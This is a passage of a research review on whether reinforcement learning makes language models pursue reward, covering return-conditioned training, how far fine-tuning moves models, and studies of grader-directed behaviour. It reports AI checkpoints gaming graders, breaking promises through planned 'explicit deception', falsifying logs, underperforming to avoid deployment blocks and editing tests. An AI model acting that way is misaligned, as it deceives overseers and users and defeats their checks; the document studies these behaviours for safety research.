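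Collecting new data also helps. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) lets the model act in the environment, then adds each run to the training data labeled with the return the model obtained instead of the return it was asked for. In the gamble, the nine in ten games that lose would be labeled −10. These labels are accurate, but the one winning game is still labeled 10, so a model asked for 10 still chooses B.

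A reward maximizer chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average. A return-conditioned model with a high label predicts the action of someone who got a lot of reward, and as the gamble shows, that person may only have been lucky. Setting the label to its maximum therefore does not make the model a reward maximizer.

### Asking for an extreme score

Luck is a special case of a more serious worry. A very high score might be rare in honest work but common when the scoring has gone wrong, in which case a model asked for that score might reproduce the behavior that received it by mistake.

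Suppose the scores recorded by a working sensor follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In one run in 10,000, the sensor fails and reports a number anywhere between 0 and 200, whatever the robot did. The table describes which runs in the record a request for each score would select. The last column shows the average score a working sensor would have given those runs.

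| Score requested | Share of matching runs with a broken sensor | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | under 0.01% | 70 |
| 80 | 0.1% | 80 |
| 90 | 4% | 89 |
| 100 | 77% | 61 |
| 110 | 99.9% | 50 |

Requesting a higher reward improves the model's actual performance up to 90. By 110, the model is imitating average runs in which the sensor happened to break, so the higher request has gained nothing. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern will appear wherever the highest recorded rewards come more often from errors than from real success. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for accepting only responses that score above a threshold. Hubinger and colleagues argue that requests for ever more astonishing work make a hidden AI the most likely author.

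The failure is harmless in this example because the robot had no influence on the sensor. If some recorded runs had instead scored 110 because the robot knocked the sensor loose, those runs would have an action in common, and the model would repeat it when asked for 110. It would then be tampering with its own reward channel, as proponents of the older argument feared, even though reward is not its goal. Unlike a wireheading agent, however, it would leave the sensor alone when asked for 80, a difference that matters for safety.

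The objection holds only if the record contains tampering or the model can infer that tampering would explain the score. Small models trained on robot data probably cannot make that inference. When Emmons and colleagues requested scores that no recorded policy had earned, their network fell back on behaviour it had learned. Chen and colleagues reported that in the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a higher score than any in the recorded games could improve play, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. A large language model, however, has been trained on text about cheats, broken tests and reward tampering. Given a transcript labelled with an impossibly good score, it might reasonably infer that somebody had cheated and continue the transcript accordingly. The robot experiments provide little evidence for or against this.

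Quark's labels limit the danger. Nobody can request an impossible score, because the token for the top band means only "among the best of the texts collected so far". But the bands shift as the model's new texts join the collection. If each round trained the model only on the best fifth of its latest output, after three rounds it would be writing what had originally been the top 0.8%. Many rounds of moderate requests can therefore have the same effect as one extreme request, and texts that the scorer overrates will rise through the bands along with good ones. Repeated rounds also let the model's outputs affect its later training, which doesn't happen in pretraining on a fixed corpus.

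### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continued to study return-conditioned models, but the evidence for preferring them weakened. Bhargava and colleagues had found an advantage for the Decision Transformer on tasks with rare rewards. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) re-examined those tasks in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They found that discarding the poor runs and training a simple network to copy the others worked as well or better, with less data and computation. Earlier work had already favoured other methods where rewards are frequent, so they ask whether the Decision Transformer is the right choice in any setting. Their result fits the table of robot scores, where copying the best tenth of runs came within a point of the Decision Transformer on average.

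*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still devotes a full chapter to these models. Much of the chapter covers fixes for their weaknesses, including variants designed to stitch runs together, and its worked application is controlling drones and communication networks.

A modified form of the idea has had more practical success in robotics. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model, π\*0.6, that takes as an input whether an action was better or worse than expected. A separate network supplies the expectation, so the label reflects the action's estimated advantage over the alternatives and depends much less on the luck of a single run. The company trained the model on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. It reported that on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the method more than doubled the amount of work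 done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

Language model developers have used labels of this kind as a supplement to other training methods. Google tagged a small part of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, released in 2023, with tokens for toxicity, which let developers control how toxic the model's output was. Developers mostly used reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization to train assistants to follow instructions and solve problems. One reason is that a label can only bring out behaviour that the training data already support, while a model that practises on mathematics or code with an automatic checker can find solutions that aren't in the data.

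## How far fine-tuning moves a model from its pretraining

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with an automatic checker teaches a model anything it had not already learned in pretraining. Much of the case against the reward-maximizer picture rests on the view that an assistant is a predictor that later training has only adjusted. If reinforcement learning builds a large part of the finished system, we can infer less about that system from facts about pretraining, such as its lack of any incentive to steer events.

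### What "light RLHF" meant

The phrase "pretraining + light RLHF" comes from a 2024 debate about Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which found it implausible that scaling up networks and training them this way would produce a model that schemes against its developers. Turner excluded training meant to make an AI agentic and autonomous from this claim, but did not say how much RLHF counts as light.

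In the discussion that followed, one commenter proposed calling RLHF light if it steers a model at a high level without teaching it anything qualitatively new. One round of direct preference optimization on fewer than 100,000 examples would surely count as light, but the commenter was unsure where the limit lay. The amount of computation is only a rough guide, because the test concerns what a model learns. The commenter accepted that a little reinforcement learning could in principle change a model a lot, but did not think this happened in practice.

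The commenter also argued that if RLHF teaches no new skills, developers can train a second copy of the base model to watch the first, and the watcher will be just as competent. Another participant objected that equal competence may not be enough, because some things are easier to do than to detect. A chess program with more time to search can beat an identical copy of itself, and a programmer can hide a flaw that an equally good programmer overlooks. The first commenter replied that the watcher would see everything the model saw and check every action, which should at least catch individual actions that are plainly bad.

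### Evidence from the first assistants

The compute used to train InstructGPT fits the idea that fine-tuning is a light adjustment. Ouyang and colleagues report it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.13% of that amount, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. The 60 includes the text prediction that OpenAI mixed into the reinforcement learning stage.

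Fine-tuning changed behaviour much more than these shares suggest. Ouyang and colleagues say that RLHF made their models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. But much of the improvement seems to have come from getting the model to use what it already knew. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Only a tiny part of the fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, so InstructGPT's French must have come almost entirely from pretraining. GPT-3 could also do such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully.

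In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little tuning an assistant needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from question-and-answer forums and wikiHow, and used no reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The 1,000 examples contained only single exchanges, yet the model could hold a longer conversation, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

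Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The experiment shows that a thousand examples are enough to make a decent assistant, but not that other developers' training was equally superficial. The crowd workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

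A more direct test compares a model's choices before and after tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable token. They then checked how highly the base model ranked each of those tokens, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that tuning had made much more likely mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot", while the facts in the answers were usually what the base model would have written.

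The agreement somewhat overstates the evidence for the hypothesis, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", a good predictor will continue the refusal. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the model helps at all. Comparing ranks also hides changes in probability, since both models can rank the same token first even if one gives it a probability of 40% and the other 99%.

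A second experiment by Lin and colleagues, which involved no tuning, gives better evidence. They put a general instruction and three sample answers before each question and had base models continue the text. Some of these models matched or beat their tuned counterparts, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose chat version had gone through RLHF. Marks and colleagues recall that Anthropic researchers made a rudimentary assistant in a similar way in 2021, with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. If a prompt can reproduce most of what tuning does, conditioning fairly describes how that tuning affects answers to ordinary questions.

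The hypothesis holds up less well on tasks with right answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and others on 1,000 examples of either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The copies trained on a specific task did far better at it, so there was more to learn than a chatbot's style. But a thousand examples are too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so the extra gain may still have come largely from drawing out what the model had learned in pretraining.

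Even purely stylistic changes may matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert complains that RLHF's early reputation as "just style transfer" made it sound unimportant. He argues that style is central to RLHF's value and improves a model's abilities as well as its users' experience.

### Training on answers a program can check

The reasoning models that followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, depend on a different kind of reinforcement learning, verifiable-reward training, in which a program checks each answer and no reward model is needed. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers can give the model as many problems as they can check automatically, without paying anyone to compare answers.

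A common algorithm, GRPO, works on groups of answers. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight, and the checker marks each one. The algorithm then gives solution i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and makes every token of a solution more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right solutions score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. The checker looks only at the result, so a wrong turn in the middle of a solution gets the same credit as the step that corrected it.

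If all eight solutions fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

Verifiable-reward training can only reinforce solutions that the model has found by itself, which is the best theoretical reason to expect the model to stay close to its pretraining. But the model changes as it trains. Learning to check its arithmetic on easy problems may help it solve a harder one, and solving that one may lead to others, so a long run could end far from where it began. How far depends on how long developers keep training and whether anything limits how much the model changes.

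### More computation and no penalty

Reinforcement learning's share of training computation has grown since InstructGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 hours of processor time, or 5.5% of the 2.66 million hours used to pretrain the base model. For V3.2, at the end of 2025, it reported that everything after pretraining took more than 10% of the computation used for pretraining. At a product launch in July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". It gave no breakdown that outsiders could check, but if the claim is true, reinforcement learning's share was dozens of times larger than InstructGPT's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, says that the leading laboratories are still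 scaling up reinforcement learning massively.

Pretraining corrects a model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a 10,000-token solution that a checker marks right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information about how to do better. Reinforcement learning's share of computation therefore probably exaggerates how much it teaches. That share is still large enough to rule out one simple argument for the premise, that reinforcement learning is too small a stage to have done much.

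Several recipes from 2025 also dropped the KL penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six algorithms without it "to avoid constraining model learning", following two earlier systems, DAPO and Oat-Zero.

Dropping the penalty removes the mathematical basis for calling this stage Bayesian conditioning. When the reward is simply right or wrong, as with Khalifa's yes-or-no tests, the best model under any positive penalty gives right answers in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Without a penalty, every model that is always right scores equally well, even one that writes in a shorthand no person has ever used. Any resemblance to the starting model must then come from how training proceeds.

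Conditioning still gives a useful baseline for judging how far fine-tuning has moved a model. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, conditioning it on success moves it by −log p nats. That is 0.69 for a problem it solves half the time and 5.5 for one it solves once in 256 attempts. A model that has moved much further than this on a problem has changed in ways that weren't needed to get the answer right.

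Restoring a weak penalty may not help. When Yue and colleagues added one with β at 0.001, the same strength as in Anthropic's early training, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt as it was without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts. A penalty that weak barely offsets the reward, which explains why it would do little good but not why it did harm. The result also comes from a single comparison.

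### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether training on checked answers lets a model solve problems that its starting model could not, or only makes it succeed more often. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and when k is in the hundreds it shows roughly how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

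Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
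| 256 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks only once, but it has lost two abilities the base model had and gained no new ones.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern. On mathematics, code and problems with pictures, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

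A base model with hundreds of attempts might reach some correct answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The results for code showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to guess. The trained model's less varied output explains at most part of the gap. When the researchers made its output as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model.

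They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model already tended to write solutions like these. This check used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it is weak evidence that *all* the trained model's ways of reasoning were already present in the base model.

The comparison is most informative about pretraining for mathematics, where most of the starting points were plain base models. For code and pictures, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, so the experiments show only what one more stage added. One of the code models started from a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself produced by large-scale reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Yue and colleagues found that learning from R1's reasoning did extend a model's range, and they attribute this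 to new patterns of reasoning from the stronger teacher. If they are right, R1's own reinforcement learning is one possible source of those patterns.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would give a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported that it does. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model did better than its starting model at many values of k, and solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed however many attempts it got. The largest gains came where the starting model had been weakest. A model that small has seen less in pretraining, so it probably had more left to learn.

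*ProRL* kept a KL penalty but regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved between replacements, but not how far it moved in total. Conditioning can also be done in stages, but the result of many unfinished stages may not be the original model conditioned on anything simple.

Cai and colleagues tried more deliberately to extend the range of problems models could solve, using five models with seven or eight billion parameters. Ordinary verifiable-reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average, which agrees with the earlier finding. They then ran three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they picked ten problems that a model rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's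 worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. This raised the share to 9.8 points above that of the base models.

So few examples can hardly have taught the models much mathematics by themselves, and reinforcement learning presumably trained the models to apply what the examples contained to other problems. But the missing ideas came from outside the models, so the result supports Yue's conclusion about ordinary training at least as much as it supports the title's claim for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues also cite studies that reach a more favourable view of ordinary training by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer.

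Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the task about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail every attempt in a test that allows 256. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will finish the task 36% of the time. By the pass@k measure, this is a new ability, even though training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take. The distinction between new and existing abilities is fairly clear for a short math problem but much less so for a week of programming.

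The second description matters more for the older argument about AI risk. A system that can carry out a long plan is dangerous in ways that one with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is not, even if each step was familiar from pretraining.

### How much the weights and outputs move

Another way to measure the distance is to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Reinforcement learning, in which they included direct preference optimization, noticeably changed only 5 to 30% of the weights, while fine-tuning on demonstrations changed far more. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights it had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

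Even 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, nearly three times as many as the smallest GPT-2 had in total. The changes were also spread through almost every part of the network. A weight counts as unchanged when its movement is too small to register, so the share counted as changed depends on the precision of the measurement.

Outputs are a better guide than weights to how far fine-tuning has moved a model, since a change in the weights matters only through what the model does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on examples. Among models that learned the task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, and reinforcement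 learning tended to find solutions with a small divergence even without a penalty for diverging. They attribute this to the model learning from its own answers. Each update shifts probability among things the model already writes, whereas examples from another source can pull it towards text it would never have produced.

This is the best evidence for the view that training can keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty, as Hubinger and colleagues supposed when they defended their conditioning hypothesis. But it shows only that reinforcement learning moves a model less than the other method does for the same gain. A much longer run on many more tasks has more gains to make, so it could still move the model further.

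### Which systems the premise describes

The premise that reinforcement learning only adjusts what pretraining built fits InstructGPT and the open chat models of 2022 and 2023 well. Users could get most of what they valued in those models from the base model with a good prompt or a thousand examples. The premise was already doubtful for the leading models of early 2024. The commenter who proposed the test for light RLHF suspected that developers had trained GPT-4 and Claude 3 with a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and was unsure whether "light" still described their training.

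In the open mathematics models of 2025, a short run of verifiable-reward training greatly improves accuracy but seldom lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve in hundreds of attempts. Nobody outside the companies can repeat Yue's comparison of trained and base models for the largest reasoning models, from o1 and o3 to Grok 4 and its successors, because their base models are not public. Results from small models are a poor guide to these larger ones, since *ProRL* suggests that the outcome can depend on how long the training runs.

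Fine-tuning could give a model new aims even if it added no new abilities. As Ngo and colleagues argued, reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's habit of using what it learned about its graders in pretraining. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking tended to rise during o3's reinforcement learning.

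## Large-scale reinforcement learning and models that aim at the grader

The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is probably the most direct evidence yet for the older argument's third premise, that a system trained on reward comes to aim at it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers measured. Discussions of reasoning models often conflate cheating on a task, thinking about the grader, and acting on a belief about what the grader rewards.

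### Cheating, thinking about the grader and serving it

A coding model that marks every difficult test to be skipped is reward hacking, because its program passes without working. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that such a model may have learned a trick without ever reasoning about how anyone scores its work.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. In one test it describes, a late checkpoint of o3, a copy saved towards the end of a training run, was told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, noted that anyone who inspected the record would see it, and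 concluded that it had better obey. It followed the instruction, but its stated reason was the risk of getting caught.

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from Højmark's group, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

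A model can reason at length about its grader and then act without regard to how it will be graded. Even a strongly reward-seeking model can behave flawlessly, as long as it predicts that good behaviour will score well. An ordinary test then cannot distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

### Reasoning about graders during and after training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. Metagaming became more common during this training, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

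In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain why the model mentioned graders more often there. Metagaming also varied with the model's incentives. In another test, the model learned that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its remarks about being in an evaluation became much more common during training. When the researchers told the model that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, they found no such increase.

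Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that rewarded underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large fall in the log test is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped writing its reasons down. Metagaming appears to be rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

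Højmark and colleagues collect several similar signs from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

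Written reasoning is still a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and the beliefs it does mention often match its actions poorly. A better measure is whether changing the model's beliefs about the grader would change what it does.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark's group, at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, answered this question by changing the model's belief about what the grader prefers while keeping the task the same. They trained the model to predict documents written as though the belief were true. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models doubt such statements. When a prompt contrasted the grader's preference with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

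Their simplest experiments concern coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop, and for most purposes either will do. The researchers described an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for comprehensions while users prefer loops. A language model turned each party's preference into roughly 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy of the model under study trained on all of these. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences exchanged. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

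gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops − rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

Describing only one party's preference did not work, because the model could infer that the other party shared it. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties opposing preferences rules out this explanation for the model's behaviour.

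The documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI behaves, so the model itself has to connect what the grader rewards to its own behavior. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, a model could become more reward-seeking by imitating the Claude it had read about.

Højmark and colleagues measure the gap in log odds instead of percentage points when they average over many tasks. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the second cuts the remaining cases from 10% to 1%. In log odds, the first rise is 0.36 and the second is 2.4.

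### The results for o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, none of which had safety training. They used three style choices (comprehensions, the type of quotation mark, and how a program handles errors) and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. Combining six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions gave 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. The researchers ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

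On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party it conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other sets, including the realistic programming exercises.

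The second experiment tested honesty instead of style. In the broken-promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

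| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it trained on the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying, while telling it that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length.

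In a transcript that the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests and that admitting defeat would fail them. It planned to make the promise and break it, called this "explicit deception", and went ahead. In the log-falsification test, the difference between the two sets of documents was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

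### Checks on the method and its limits

A method like this could favour the grader no matter which model it was applied to. To check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they had the model act on behalf of the chosen party, kept the runs in which it did what that party wanted, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like its own goal. They then trained the model on the edited runs.

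On short Python problems, the method always correctly identified which party a version had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader's preference over users' by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had shifted towards users. That may be correct, but it means the sign of the gap is a less reliable guide than how much the gap changed from the original model.

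A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that contained the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, but most of the other tests showed changes in the same direction. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's earlier impression that the training had a stronger effect on that model.

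The documents never mentioned editing test files, which has nothing to do with the choice of loop. If the cheating models had learned only how to defeat tests, there would be no reason for their coding style to match the grader's supposed preferences. They seem to have learned something more general about satisfying the grader.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark's group also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that training on the documents had not worked. If one party's documents were more convincing than another's, that would bias the size of a gap, but it alone would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

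A harder worry is that later checkpoints may have been better at absorbing and recalling the documents. The flat results for pairs without the grader don't entirely rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would show no gap however well it remembered the documents, while a slight, constant preference for the grader would look larger as memory improved. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the trend.

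Taken at face value, the study supports part of the older argument's third premise. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards, against its developers' known wishes. But the study doesn't show why the model does so. Its definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

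### Broad misalignment after reward hacking

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewarding a model for cheating could also make it misaligned in ways that had little to do with graders, in situations unlike those in which it had cheated.

The persona selection model explains this in the same way as the results on insecure code. Reinforcing a cheat that the developers plainly didn't want gives more weight to a character who cheats knowingly. As this explanation implies, permitting the cheat through inoculation prompting reduces the misalignment, though it doesn't always eliminate it. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which misalignment remained after common remedies but appeared only in certain contexts.

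The late o3 checkpoint lied and falsified logs but, by contrast, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of a villainous persona in it. It gave no misaligned answers when they ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid's study and the original work on insecure code. Successful reward hacking had been very rare in the part of training they examined, so on the persona account, training had provided little evidence to favour a character who cheats.

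A comment on the forum version, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation and oversight*, suggests another reason. Before taking a misaligned action, the model often reasoned its way to an interpretation in which the developers wanted that action. In effect, it may have written its own inoculation prompt. This is speculation, but it would explain how a model could repeatedly act against its developers' wishes without coming to resemble a villain. In any case, a model can be strongly reward-seeking without any apparent ill will, and a test designed to catch malice will miss such a model.

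### Whether reward is the goal

By 2025, reward hacking was common enough that people asked Turner whether it had refuted his 2022 essay. He answered in December that it had not, because "reward hacking" covers two things. An AI might try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Or it might find a solution that scores well but that nobody intended, such as writing the expected test answers into its program. He argued that his essay concerned the first, while nearly everything people had observed was the second. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which training led a Claude model by stages towards editing its own reward function. The model edited the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

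Turner does not accept a model's remarks about reward as proof either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely about doing well, or imitating how AIs reason in texts it has read. It might also want reward as a means to something else. The older argument described only a system that wants reward for its own sake.

He withdrew his 2022 argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. A pretrained language model already knows what reward is when reinforcement learning begins. For this and other reasons, he now considers a true reward optimizer more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unprompted. He would concede that he was wrong if such a system, in varied settings, chose getting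 reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

The broken-promise result doesn't meet this standard, since the o3 checkpoint lied so it could finish its task. The even-number result comes closer, because the model satisfied a grader instead of doing what the user had asked. But it was one example selected by the researchers, and the model didn't try to change the scoring. The standard may also be hard to apply. If a model has to make a program run fast and overwrites the timer to always read zero, one could call this either reward tampering or an unintended solution.

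Gwern considers Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* harmful and holds that humans and language models do optimize reward. In September 2023, Turner had added a note limiting the essay's claim to methods such as PPO, which build no model of the environment. Gwern argues that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a system that does pursue reward.

His example is a gambling machine with two arms, only one of which pays well. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left arm because left paid during training, and it keeps pulling left if someone then swaps the arms. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and receives the record of past payouts, over many games in which the arms sometimes change places. After a swap, that network will try the old arm a few more times and then move to the other one, with no further training.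 Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, with a 1% chance that they have just been swapped. Each failure to pay multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99, so the best policy changes arms after the fourth.

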